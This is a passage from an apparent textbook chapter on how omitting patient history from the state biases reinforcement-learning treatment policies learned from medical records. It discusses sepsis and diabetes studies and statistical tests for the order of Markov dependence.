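\text{if everyone gets it:}\quad & \sum_h \Pr(h)\,\Pr(\text{survive} \mid h, \text{give}) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.70.
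\end{aligned}
$$

Data from a million more patients would only make the estimate of 0.82 more precise. The two sums are equal if earlier fluid doesn't affect the doctors' choice, or if it doesn't affect survival once we know the state and the treatment. The second condition is part of the Markov assumption, so recorded history can't be a confounder if the state is Markov.

If the doctors had flipped a coin for each patient, the analyst would have correctly found 70% survival with the litre and 72.5% without. Survival under a policy learned without the history would still have been 2.5 percentage points lower than under the best policy, but a harmful treatment would not have looked good.

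### Careful doctors, worse policies

The one-state table for treat-or-wait went wrong even when doctors chose at random. The problem gets worse when doctors know that a second dose in a row is toxic. If they treat a fraction $q$ of the time right after a treatment, then a fraction $q$ of all treatments follow another treatment, and the average reward of a treatment is $1-3q$. This average doesn't depend on how often they treat after a wait.

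Suppose the doctors treat half the time after a wait but only 5% of the time after a treatment, so they treat in about 34% of all hours. In their records a treatment earns 0.85 on average, so Q-learning recommends constant treatment, with a predicted value of 8.5 and a true value of −17. If they treated at random at the same rate, a treatment would earn slightly less than 0 on average, and Q-learning would recommend never treating. Doctors who alternate perfectly between treating and waiting follow the best possible policy. Because they always avoid the toxicity, their records contain no sign of it and lead to the most misleading prediction, a value of 10 for constant treatment.

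### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is the standard test case for learning treatment policies from records. Doctors support blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors but don't agree on the best doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the best-known attempt, the AI Clinician, from 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018).

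Komorowski and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped similar blocks. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the system used 750 of these clusters as its states. Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 options. The only reward came at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The table of states and actions was small enough that they could solve the Bellman equation directly.

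They tested the learned policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The doctors had given vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have given them 30% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the ones the policy recommended.

The state did contain a little history, since it included a running total of the patient's fluid output, as Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* But patients in the same cluster can have quite different pasts, and there was too little data to divide the clusters much further. The training data held at most about 246,000 blocks for 18,750 combinations of state and action, or at most about 13 for each on average.

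Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, learned sepsis policies from 100 clusters of current measurements, then repeated the clustering from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices, and with 200 clusters the agreement fell to 14%. If the clusters had captured everything relevant, the policies should have agreed far more often, although sparse data could also explain some of the disagreement. Gottesman and colleagues say that whether the state should include the last vasopressor dose, the cumulative dose, or every dose depends on the clinical problem.

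Later sepsis studies differed in how much history they included. One group replaced the clusters with a neural network's summary of the current measurements, and another used a recurrent network to summarize all the measurements so far. Neither included past treatments in the state. Some recent work still uses short states. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, describe the patient as a hidden-state process, but train on a state made of the current observation and the time since the last one. They try to make up for the lost information by giving old measurements less weight in the reward. This may discourage overconfidence in stale data, but the program still lacks a record of what the patient has already received.

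### Adding past treatment to the state

The sensitivity analysis by Lu and colleagues shows how much leaving past doses out of the state can matter. They repeatedly trained a deep version of Q-learning on the records of 7,956 sepsis patients from the same Boston database, changing one design choice at a time. In the standard version, each step lasted an hour, and the state combined a recurrent network's summary of all the measurements so far with the total fluid and total vasopressor given up to the previous step. The reward was the hourly change in the patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days.

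Lu and colleagues then removed the two treatment totals and compared what the programs recommended for every recorded hour of the test patients. Without the totals, the program recommended some vasopressor at every time point. Its recommended use of vasopressors was 1.6 to 1.8 times as high as with the totals, and its recommended use of fluids was 1.7 to 3.1 times as high. With a different type of recurrent network, the program without the totals recommended the maximum dose of both treatments most of the time.

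Both versions included the full history of measurements, so past blood pressure and laboratory results did not make up for leaving out past doses.

Lu and colleagues explain the result with the same reasoning that the table of 2,000 patients illustrates. A patient who has already had a lot of treatment is less likely to get more and more likely to do badly. If the state leaves out past treatment, the untreated group contains many of these patients, so treatment looks better than it is. The treat-or-wait example suggests a further cause, because its one-state table can recommend constant treatment even when doctors choose at random. Both errors shift the recommendations towards more treatment here, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

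Lu and colleagues stress that they had no ground truth to show whether the more aggressive policy was better, because nobody had treated patients according to either policy. They also put little trust in estimates of the policies' values, which can be noisy and biased, so they compared the recommendations instead. Their case for including past treatment rests on the causal argument and on the medical judgement that giving every patient vasopressors every hour is obviously harmful.

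Even with the totals included, the learned policy was not fit for use. The program still gave vasopressors far more often than doctors did. Among the least severely ill patients, it was five to seven times as likely as doctors to give them, but it rarely gave the sickest patients maximum doses, though doctors often did. Other design choices also changed the policy. Using four-hour steps instead of hourly ones raised the frequency of vasopressors by 40%, and changing the random starting weights of the network led to noticeably different policies with similar estimated values. Theory predicted the direction of the change from including treatment totals in advance, but Lu and colleagues had no clear explanation for the effects of most of the other choices.

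### What doctors' choices depend on

A state that contains everything behind the doctors' choices removes confounding, so it is useful to know how much history that takes. Matsson and colleagues measured how well different summaries of a patient's past predict the next treatment in four sets of records, covering Alzheimer's disease, rheumatoid arthritis, sepsis and chronic lung disease. The results for 20,932 sepsis patients were:

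| Information in the state | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Current measurements | 82.1 | 84.1 |
| Previous treatment | 88.0 | 91.1 |
| Current measurements and previous treatment | 91.3 | 94.7 |
| The same, plus running totals | 91.9 | 95.3 |
| The same, plus totals and two earlier steps | 92.3 | 95.5 |
| Full history, with a recurrent network | – | 95.7 |

The scores measure how well a model separates the cases in which doctors chose a treatment from those in which they didn't. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The previous treatment alone predicts the next one better than all the current measurements together. Once the state includes the latest measurements, the last treatment and running totals, adding more past steps barely raises the score.

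Despite the averages, the previous treatment is a poor predictor of the next one in the first few blocks, and it does worse for patients whose condition is changing quickly. Later in a stay, doctors often repeat the last dose, so a model can score well by predicting no change. But the decisions that matter most for a new policy may be the rare ones where doctors changed the treatment.

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from this finding and uses the latest information and a few simple summaries as the state. For sepsis, a single decision tree with this state scored 86.9, compared with 88.1 for a recurrent network with the full history. For rheumatoid arthritis, the best combination of trees scored 94.9, compared with 91.8 for the recurrent network. So more history is not always better in practice, because a simple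 model with the right structure can make better use of limited data.

But a summary that predicts doctors' choices may be too short for learning a policy, which needs a state that predicts how patients respond. The Matsson studies weren't designed to test whether it is. In the original treat-or-wait example, the doctors choose at random, so history doesn't help predict their choices, but the best policy still depends on the previous action. Even when the concern is confounding, a small loss in prediction is only partly reassuring, because a consideration that rarely arises can have a large effect on survival while hardly changing the average score.

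### Conditioning on the full history

Statisticians have studied the same problem for decades under the name *dynamic treatment regimes*, which are rules that adapt treatment to how a patient has responded so far. Their methods usually condition on the whole recorded history, not just the latest measurements, and keep the problem manageable by limiting the number of treatment decisions to a few.

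Suppose a doctor chooses a first drug for depression and decides after eight weeks whether to continue, switch or add another. Let $h_1$ be everything known at the first decision, $h_2$ everything known at the second, including the first drug and the response to it, and $Y$ the final outcome. The analyst works backwards:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_2(h_2, a_2) &= \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid h_2, a_2\,],\\
Q_1(h_1, a_1) &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\max_{a_2} Q_2(h_2, a_2) \mid h_1, a_1\,\bigr].
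\end{aligned}
$$

This is the Bellman equation over full histories, and the deadline makes the recursion finite. In a two-hour version of treat-or-wait that starts after a wait, $Q_2$ has separate entries for treating in the second hour after a wait (+1) and after a treatment (−2). With a discount factor of 0.9, treating first and then waiting is worth 1, and waiting first and then treating is worth 0.9. As with the two-state table earlier, how often the doctors treated doesn't affect these values if every combination of history and action occurs in the records.

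Instead of the Markov assumption, the method needs *sequential exchangeability*, which means that among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice of treatment is independent of how the patients would do under each treatment. Earlier doses are in the history $h_2$, so they can't cause confounding. Researchers can guarantee the condition by running a trial that randomizes patients again at each decision.

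The approach is hard to apply in intensive care. With 25 options at each decision, two decisions allow 625 treatment sequences, but the 18 four-hour blocks of a sepsis record allow about $10^{25}$. The analyst then has to assume something about how earlier doses act, for instance that only their total matters, which again replaces the full history with a summary. The analyst can at least base that assumption on what doctors know about the drug.

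### Confounders that a longer history does not fix

Longer histories help only with what the hospital recorded. A doctor may notice that a patient's skin is cold and mottled and give a vasopressor for that reason, without recording the skin's condition. If the skin is a sign of danger, the drug will look more harmful than it is. The recorded measurements could still satisfy the first-order Markov assumption if these signs are unrelated to anything earlier in the record. A test of whether older observations improve predictions would then find no problem. Matsson (2025) notes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* that no statistical check can verify that a state contains every confounder.

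*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports a misleading result that had little to do with missing history. The study used a Korean stroke registry of 129,033 patients, 44,894 of them in the main analysis, to learn which drugs to give to prevent further clots. It covered only two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge. The state had 421 features, including the severity of the stroke and medication taken before the stroke, and 98.3% of the features were the same at both decisions. Nearly all of the few that could change recorded the treatment, so a longer history would have added very little.

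The learned policy at first appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069 on a scale based on disability after three months. When Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration to the reward, the advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which is still only about 6% of the smallest difference that patients would consider important. Rhee then used a separate model to predict the rewards from information available before treatment, and subtracted those predictions from the rewards. The advantage shrank to 0.0025, which is compatible with no improvement. When the outcome was disability after one year, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

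Rhee's explanation is that the reward reflected how ill patients were to begin with, and the method mistook part of this for an effect of treatment. If the Q-values were exact, though, subtracting a prediction based only on admission data from the final reward would not affect the comparison, because it would change the value of both policies by the same amount for each patient. So the one-year result suggests that including severity in the state was not enough for the fitted Q-values to separate it from the effect of treatment.

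In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) studied sepsis treatment using a check that is routine in medical statistics but rare in reinforcement learning. The check weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they received. If the probabilities are right, the weighted treatment groups should look alike. In the table of 2,000 patients, the 800 treated patients with little earlier fluid each get a weight of $1/0.8$, and the 200 with a lot get $1/0.2$. Both fluid groups then count as 1,000 patients, as they also do among the untreated after weighting.

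Spear and colleagues used the standard sepsis set-up, with four-hour steps and 25 actions, and estimated from the current state how likely doctors were to choose each action. On test patients, the weights made the treatment groups more alike for only the first two steps. When fluids were the only treatment, which left five actions, the weights did so for the first four steps. Two common ways of reducing extreme weights seemed to restore the balance at later steps, but only because they made the weights almost equal, which is nearly the same as not weighting.

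Spear and colleagues can't tell whether these results come from hidden confounding, a poor model of the doctors' choices, or noise, so the results don't show that missing history was to blame. The check is also less reliable after the first step, because it compares patients whose earlier doses differed, and those doses may have changed the later measurements. Even in a randomized trial, patients who got a vasopressor in the first block should have higher blood pressure in the second, so the drugs' effects may explain some of the imbalance. The study is stronger evidence that these sepsis policies haven't been shown to be free of bias than that they have any particular bias.

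The check is also less sensitive to hidden confounders than Spear and colleagues suggest. If the analyst in the 2,000-patient example leaves out earlier fluid, every patient has a 50% chance of treatment, and the weighted groups match perfectly on everything in the state. The imbalance shows up only if someone compares the groups on earlier fluid.

### Why evaluation with the same state misses the error

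Off-policy evaluation has the same blind spot. Suppose the analyst wants to check the predicted 82% survival from giving everyone the extra litre. There are several standard ways to do it:

- **Q-values:** the average outcome of treated patients in this state is 82%.
- **Importance sampling:** in this state the doctors gave the litre half the time, so each treated patient gets a weight of 2 and each untreated patient a weight of 0. The result is $2 \times 820 / 2{,}000$, or 82%.
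- **Doubly robust evaluation:** this starts from the Q-values and uses the weights to correct any remaining error. The weighted errors average zero, so the result is again 82%.

The true answer is 70%. The methods agree because they all treat patients with different amounts of earlier fluid as interchangeable, and testing on new patients from the same hospital would give 82% again. With earlier fluid included, the weights are $1/0.8$ and $1/0.2$, and importance sampling gives

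$$\frac{720/0.8 + 100/0.2}{2{,}000} = \frac{900 + 500}{2{,}000} = 0.70.$$

Komorowski and colleagues compared patients whose treatment matched the recommendation with those whose treatment didn't, and this comparison has the same weakness. In the example, the learned policy recommends the litre for everyone. Of the patients whose treatment matched this harmful advice, 82% survived, compared with 65% of the others.

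Unlike methods based on Q-values, importance sampling over a sequence of decisions doesn't need the patient's response to be Markov, as long as the weights use the correct probabilities of the doctors' choices and the rewards come from the full recorded run. In treat-or-wait with random doctors, it would eventually find the true value of −17 for constant treatment. But if the doctors treat 20% of the time, only about one run in ten million contains ten treatments in a row. When doctors use history that the state lacks, the probabilities estimated from that state are also wrong.

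Sepsis evaluations have both problems. Matsson and colleagues (2025) tested policies on records from 2,297 patients, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. The doctors' policy scored 71.6, and a deep Q-learning policy scored 89.3. A policy that chose treatments at random scored 97.9, which would mean that 99% of patients survive. The estimates for the Q-learning and random policies each rested on the equivalent of fewer than two patients, because so few records matched the treatments those policies chose. A policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment scored 74.1, and its estimate rested on the equivalent of 64 patients.

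Some errors are large enough to spot with simple arithmetic. Gottesman and colleagues estimated the value of a learned sepsis policy at about 70, using a model built on the policy's own states. With their discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, a policy under which every patient survived would score about 50. To reach 70, every patient would have to survive and leave intensive care in about half the usual time. Most errors would be harder to spot, since an estimate of 40 from the same model would have looked reasonable.

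An evaluation can use more history than the policy does. A policy may look only at the current measurements, while the analyst uses the measurements, the previous dose and running totals to estimate how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment. Using more history can also make the evaluation less noisy. In the rheumatoid arthritis records, Matsson and colleagues found that the weights grew much more slowly over successive treatments when the model of the doctors' choices included a fuller history, because fewer of those choices then looked improbable.

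## How can the order of dependence be found from data?

An analyst who suspects that a patient's response depends on earlier steps must decide how many of those steps to include in the state. If the order is $k$, the last $k$ observations and actions make everything earlier irrelevant, so adding an older step shouldn't improve predictions of what happens next. If it does, the order is greater than $k$.

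In treat-or-wait, suppose the doctors treat at random in 20% of hours. The average reward of a treatment is then 0.4. A treatment after a wait earns 1, which is 0.6 more than this average, and a treatment after another treatment earns −2, which is 2.4 less. To measure how closely these errors follow the previous action, code that action as 1 for treating and 0 for waiting, subtract its average of 0.2, and multiply the result by the prediction error. The average product over all treatments is

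$$0.8 \times (0.6 \times -0.2) + 0.2 \times (-2.4 \times 0.8) = -0.48.$$

An average this far from zero rules out order one. If the prediction also uses the previous action, it makes no errors, so the average is zero and the data are consistent with order two.

### Predicting forwards and backwards

With real patients, the predictions must be made from many measurements, and an older step may change the spread of outcomes without changing their average. Shi and colleagues designed their test for these conditions.

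To detect changes in spread, they predict cosines and sines of the measurements instead of the measurements themselves. Suppose the next reading is always 0 after one history, and is −1 or +1 with equal probability after another. The average reading is 0 in both cases, but the average cosine of the reading is 1 in the first case and 0.54 in the second. For a measurement $y$ and a frequency $\mu$, the cosine and sine combine into $e^{i\mu y} = \cos(\mu y) + i \sin(\mu y)$. The average of this quantity, as a function of $\mu$, is the *characteristic function* of $y$, and it determines the whole distribution of $y$.

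Write $x_t = (o_t, a_t)$ for an observation and the action that follows it. A forward predictor $\varphi$ estimates the average wave of the next observation from the current pair. A backward predictor $\psi$ estimates the average wave of the previous pair, also from the current one. If the process is first-order, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(e^{i\mu o_{t+q+1}} - \varphi(\mu \mid x_{t+q})\bigr)\bigl(e^{i\nu x_{t-1}} - \psi(\nu \mid x_t)\bigr)\Bigr] = 0$$

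for all frequencies $\mu$ and $\nu$ and every gap $q = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ With $q = 0$, this is the calculation from treat-or-wait: the error in predicting the next observation, times the error in guessing the previous step. Larger gaps compare steps that are further apart.

The backward predictor limits the damage from a poor forward predictor. Suppose a treatment always earns 1, so that history is irrelevant, but the forward predictor wrongly gives 0.7. Its error is 0.3 every time. If the backward predictor correctly gives a 20% probability that the previous action was a treatment, its errors average zero, and so do the products of the two predictors' errors. If it gives 30% instead, its errors average −0.1 and the products average −0.03, which looks like a small violation. The false signal is roughly the product of the two predictors' errors, so it vanishes if either predictor is right,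 a property called *double robustness*.

It also means that neither predictor has to be very accurate. With $N$ transitions, chance variation in the average shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the false signal becomes negligible by comparison if both errors shrink faster than $1/N^{1/4}$. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* that without the backward predictor, the false signal would be as large as the forward predictor's error.

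The full test has five steps:

1. Draw 100 random pairs of frequencies.
2. Split the runs into three groups. Train both predictors on two of the groups and compute their errors on the third, then rotate the groups.
3. Average the products for each pair of frequencies and each gap from 0 to 8. With separate real and imaginary parts, this gives 1,800 numbers.
4. Multiply each number by the square root of the number of products behind it, and take the largest in absolute value.
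5. Simulate how large this maximum would be by chance, using random numbers with matching variances and correlations. Reject the Markov assumption if the real maximum is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

The predictors are random forests, which average many decision trees. One forest can work for all 100 frequencies because it only determines how much weight each recorded case gets in a prediction.

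To find the order, the analyst runs the test on stacked states with $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ and stops at the first $k$ that the test doesn't reject. If the test rejects every $k$ up to a limit such as 10, Shi and colleagues conclude that the process has a hidden state. They tried the procedure on simulated diabetes patients with a true order of four. The false alarm rate was about equal to the test's significance level in almost all settings, and with more patients the test more often rejected orders below four.

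One requirement of the test that matters for medical data is that the observations and the action must determine the reward. The analyst can always meet this requirement by including the reward in the next observation, but this changes the description of the process and can change its order. In treat-or-wait, the last reward is 0 after a wait and 1 or −2 after a treatment, so including it reveals the previous action and reduces the order from two to one.

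The choice of action must also depend only on the current state. If people choose their insulin based on events earlier than those the state covers, their choices can link the previous step to later ones. For gaps of one or more, the backward predictor then no longer protects against a poor forward predictor.

### Six people with diabetes

Shi and colleagues applied the test to OhioT1DM, a public dataset of eight weeks of records from each of six people with type 1 diabetes. Each observation contained the average glucose, the carbohydrates eaten and the exercise intensity over one hour, and the action was the insulin dose, grouped into five levels. For $k = 1$ to 4, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the order is $k$ or less. At a significance level of 0.01, the procedure stops at order four.

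*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) reports p-values for all ten orders, along with those from the newer test by Zhou and colleagues. The newer test uses the same formula but replaces the random forests with neural networks that learn the whole distribution of the next and previous steps. The last column gives Shi and colleagues' 2020 estimates of the value of a policy learned with each state.

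| Order $k$ | p-value, original test | p-value, newer test | Estimated policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.82 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −57.53 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | −63.77 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 | −52.57 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.243 | −56.23 |
| 6 | 0.092 | 0.421 | −60.05 |
| 7 | 0.066 | 0.436 | −63.70 |
| 8 | 0.069 | 0.485 | −54.85 |
| 9 | 0.091 | 0.360 | −65.08 |
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.338 | −59.59 |

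At a significance level of 0.05, both tests select order four. At 0.02, the newer test selects order three. At 0.1, the original test rejects every order up to nine and selects ten. Orders one and two look too low at any usual significance level, but the exact order selected depends on the level used, which is a matter of convention.

A p-value of 0.097 also doesn't show that the order is four, only that the records of six people don't contain strong evidence against it. Records from sixty people might contain that evidence. Later studies of the same data have not always kept this distinction. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) stacks four hours of data and states that this "ensures" the Markov assumption. *Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization* (2023) uses the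 same 15-number stack but more carefully calls the fourth-order property likely.

### Do the policy values support order four?

The order-four policy has the highest estimated value in the table, and Shi and colleagues take this as support for their choice. To get these values, they split the six people into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways. For each split, they learned a policy from one group and estimated its value on the other, then averaged the results. The reward is zero while glucose is between 80 and 140 mg/dL and negative outside that range. With the discount factor of 0.9, a value of −90.82 is as bad as a constant glucose level of about 204 mg/dL, and −52.57 is as bad as about 182 mg/dL.

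About 87% of the improvement between orders one and four comes from the first extra hour. After that, the values go up and down without a clear pattern. Order three does worse than order two by 6.24, while order four beats order eight by only 2.28. If random variation can produce a difference of 6.24, it can easily produce one of 2.28. The values are therefore good evidence for using more than one hour of history, but only weak evidence that it should be exactly four.

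The comparison also has the problem described in the previous chapter. The evaluation method uses the Bellman equation with the same state as the policy, so the value for $k = 1$ is correct only if the order is one, which the test rejects. Shi and colleagues also started every evaluation from situations generated by a simulator of order four. It's therefore hard to say how much better the four-hour policy would be for a real person.

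### Violations that cancel out

Ye and colleagues have two objections to this approach. One is that the test can miss some violations completely, because it averages the products over all current situations, and positive and negative products can cancel out.

A lamp with two buttons gives an extreme example. The lamp is red or green, and at every step a program flips a coin to choose a button. The "repeat" button gives the lamp the colour it had one step before the current one, and the "reverse" button gives it the other colour. The current colour and button do not help predict the next colour, but together with the previous colour they determine it completely, so the process has order two. Yet the test's average is exactly zero for $k = 1$, whatever the frequencies and the gap, because the next colour always matches the previous one after "repeat" and never does after "reverse", and the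 two cases cancel. More data would therefore not help the test detect the dependence.

Shi's survey acknowledges that tests of this kind can't detect every violation, but that they often have more power in practice than tests that can. Exact cancellation, as in the lamp example, is presumably rare in patients. Partial cancellation, where an old dose raises the response in some situations and lowers it in others, seems more plausible.

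The other objection is that errors accumulate over a sequence of tests. At a 5% significance level, the procedure wrongly rejects the true order in about 5% of datasets, however large, so its answer never becomes certain. This is a smaller problem than the missed violations, because an analyst can lower the significance level as the dataset grows.

### The ratio statistic

Ye and colleagues avoid the cancellation by squaring before they average. Let $y$ be a later observation, $x$ an older observation-action pair, and $m$ all the steps between them. Let $m_k$ be the last $k$ of those steps. If the order is at most $k$, then $x$ adds nothing to a prediction of $y$ from $m$, and

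$$\Gamma_k(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[e^{i\mu y + i\nu x} \mid m] - \mathbb{E}[e^{i\mu y} \mid m_k]\;\mathbb{E}[e^{i\nu x} \mid m]\,\bigr|^2\,\Bigr]$$

is zero for all frequencies. In the lamp example, both buttons make a positive contribution, so the violation shows up. The price is that estimation errors no longer cancel either, so with real data the result is above zero even at the true order.

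The analyst therefore needs to tell a real violation from leftover error. Ye and colleagues take the largest $\Gamma_k$ over several gaps and random frequencies, divide it by the largest value for any $k$, and call the result $M_k$ here. They then compare each order with the one before:

$$\text{ratio}_k = \frac{M_k^3 + c}{M_{k-1}^3 + c},$$

where $c$ is a small positive constant. (For $k = 1$, a fixed starting value takes the place of the missing $M_0$.) Below the true order the ratio stays above zero, at the true order it falls towards zero, and beyond it both $M$s are negligible, so the ratio is close to $c/c = 1$. The estimated order is the largest $k$ with a ratio of at most 0.5.

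Suppose $M_1 = 1$, $M_2 = 0.05$ and $M_3 = 0.03$, where the last two are pure estimation error. With $c = 0.001$, the ratio is about 0.001 at $k = 2$ and 0.91 at $k = 3$, so the method chooses two. Without $c$, the ratio at $k = 3$ would be 0.22, and the method would wrongly choose three.

Ye and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true order as the data grow, provided $c$ shrinks at a suitable rate. The method does not choose $c$, the threshold or the power from the data. Any threshold between 0 and 1 works in theory, but in practice a high one tends to overestimate the order and a low one to underestimate it, so they recommend 0.5. They also recommend setting the power to three, since a higher power makes the drop clearer but can lead to overestimates.

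In simulations of a process with order two, they compared the two methods on runs of 450 steps, repeating each setting 500 times:

| Measurements per step | Runs | Ratio method correct | Sequential test correct | Sequential test's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 98% | 99% | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 100% | 99% | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 100% | 99% | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 100% | 8% | 1 |
| 6 | 12 | 98% | 0% | 4 |
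| 6 | 18 | 100% | 0% | 4 |

With three measurements, the methods perform similarly. With six measurements and six runs, the sequential test failed to reject order one in 91% of the simulations even though order one was false, so a failure to reject it is not proof that it is true.

With more runs, the test rejected the true order, two, almost every time and usually chose four. Ye and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors may explain this, but at the significance level they used, 0.01, a valid test would wrongly reject order two in only about 1% of cases. More likely, random forests predict poorly with this many inputs, which makes the product of the two predictors' errors too large to ignore. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that the original test gives too many false alarms on ordinary time series. In a survey, Shi considers the newer test's p-values more reliable for the same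 reason. Ye and colleagues also ran the original test with only seven to nine pairs of frequencies instead of 100, which may have made it worse at detecting real violations.

In a harder version of the simulation, the dependence on the second step became weaker as the data grew. The ratio method still found order two in 84% to 100% of cases.

### Twelve people, and a different answer

Ye and colleagues then applied their method to an updated version of OhioT1DM, which has twelve people with 925 hourly steps each. The ratios for $k = 1$ to 6 were 0.500, 0.302, 0.798, 0.944, 0.925 and 0.935, so the estimated order is two.

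The lowest ratio, 0.302, is far above the zero that the theory predicts for large datasets. If we undo the cubing and ignore the small constant, the measured violation fell by about a third from order one to order two, by 7% from two to three, and by 2% to 3% at each later step. The second hour of history clearly helps most, but we can't tell from these figures whether the remaining violation is estimation error or a weak dependence on older hours. A threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5 would have given order three.

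To check the result, Ye and colleagues fitted a model of order two to the data, simulated new patients from it, and recovered order two in 73% of simulations with six patients and in all simulations with twelve or more. Shi and colleagues had run a similar check with a model of order four. Each group showed that its method would probably find the order it had reported if that order were true. Ye and colleagues only simulated data with a true order of two, so their check doesn't show whether the ratio method would find an order of four.

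### Why two and not four?

The difference in method alone may explain the disagreement. The sequential test checks for any detectable dependence beyond $k$ hours, while the ratio method finds the last large drop. If the influence of the past falls sharply after two hours and then fades slowly, the test can give four hours and the ratio method two for the same people. Too many false alarms in the original test would also raise its estimate, although the newer test also gives four at the 0.05 level.

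The people also differed in age. According to *Blood Glucose Level Time Series Forecasting*, the original six were between 40 and 60 years old, while the six in the update ranged from 20 to 80. Both analyses assume that everyone in the data follows the same process. *Policy Learning for Individualized Treatment Regimes on Infinite Time Horizon* (2023) found that glucose behaves differently in each person and analysed each person separately. When an analysis pools different people, the person's identity becomes a hidden state, which can make the order look higher than it is for any one person. But pooling alone doesn't explain the result, because it should give a higher order for the more varied group of twelve than for the original six, and the order for the twelve was lower.

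Time of day could also inflate both estimates. Glucose follows a daily rhythm, and neither state includes the hour, so an old meal may help a prediction partly by indicating what time it is. And as *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* points out, participants reported their own meals. If someone forgets to log lunch, earlier glucose readings are the only sign of it.

Order four has some support from pharmacology, because an insulin injection acts for about four hours. But this reasoning is specific to the state used here, which doesn't include insulin still active from earlier doses. Including it might lower the order for the same people, while shorter time steps might make the order much higher. *Deep Spectral Q-learning with Application to Mobile Health* (2023) replaces the hourly averages with 36 five-minute glucose readings from the past three hours, so orders two and four don't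 apply to its state.

Using a longer time step can lower the order. *Markov Decision Process Approximation Methods for Water Distribution Network Inspection and Maintenance* (2026) compares first-order and higher-order models of pipes and tanks in the US Virgin Islands and settles on 46-hour steps, at which the higher-order models predict hardly any better. Steps that long may suit pipe repairs, but insulin dosing requires more frequent decisions.

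Running both methods on each group of six, with the data prepared the same way, would narrow down the explanations. So far, both analyses indicate that one hour is too short.

### When two value estimates disagree

An analyst who cares mainly about Q-values can check them directly. As the treat-or-wait example showed, one-step estimates and averages of observed rewards can differ when the state leaves something out. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) turns this difference into a measure of partial observability.

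TD($\lambda$) is a family of temporal-difference methods in which $\lambda$ sets how far each estimate relies on observed rewards. With $\lambda = 0$, the method uses one observed reward and the estimated value of the next state. With $\lambda = 1$, it uses only observed rewards. The *lambda discrepancy* is the size of the difference between the Q-values for two settings of $\lambda$, usually averaged over states and actions according to how often they occur.

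When doctors treat at random in 20% of hours, the two estimates differ by 0.43 for treating and by 0.11 for waiting. The root-mean-square difference is 0.22, which is large compared with the policy's overall value of 0.8. This difference is zero when the state includes the previous action.

Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is always zero if each observation can come from only one hidden state. They also prove that if the discrepancy is above zero for one memoryless policy, it is above zero for almost all of them, so the choice of policy is unlikely to hide the problem.

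For some processes, however, the discrepancy is zero under every policy. In their Parity Check example, the program observes two colours in a row and must then go up if they belong to the same family and down if they don't. Neither colour is informative alone, just as neither the old colour nor the button was in the lamp example. Every observation therefore has an expected return of zero and both estimates agree, even though the program needs to remember the colours. Allen and colleagues found that adding almost any random one-bit memory to the observations makes the discrepancy appear.

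A discrepancy can show that the state is missing something, but not what is missing or how far back it lies. The theory applies to fully converged estimates, and half-trained neural networks may disagree even when the state is Markov. The theory also assumes that the policy depends only on the current observation, which may not hold for doctors' decisions in medical records. Suppose treating always earns 1 and waiting always earns 0, so the patient's response doesn't depend on the past, but the doctors alternate between the two. With one unchanging observation and a discount factor of 0.9, the one-step estimate for treating is 5.5, while the average discounted sum of observed rewards is 5.26. The two differ only because the doctors' choices depend on what they did before.

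### A score for how much history helps

Mysore's Markov violation score measures how much earlier steps help predict the next observation. A random forest first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear models then try to predict the forest's errors, one from the current step alone and the other from the current step and the two before it. The score is the proportion by which adding the earlier steps reduces the squared error, with negative results set to zero. A score of 0.2 means that the earlier steps reduce the squared error by a fifth.

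Mysore tested the score in 960 runs, covering six simulated control tasks, up to three learning algorithms for each, six kinds of sensor noise and ten random seeds. The kinds of noise differed in how much of each error carried over to the next step, from none to 90%. The score rose with this carry-over, as it was supposed to, in 7 of the 16 combinations of task and algorithm, most clearly for a simulated running robot with 17 measurements. It fell in 8 combinations and showed no clear trend in one.

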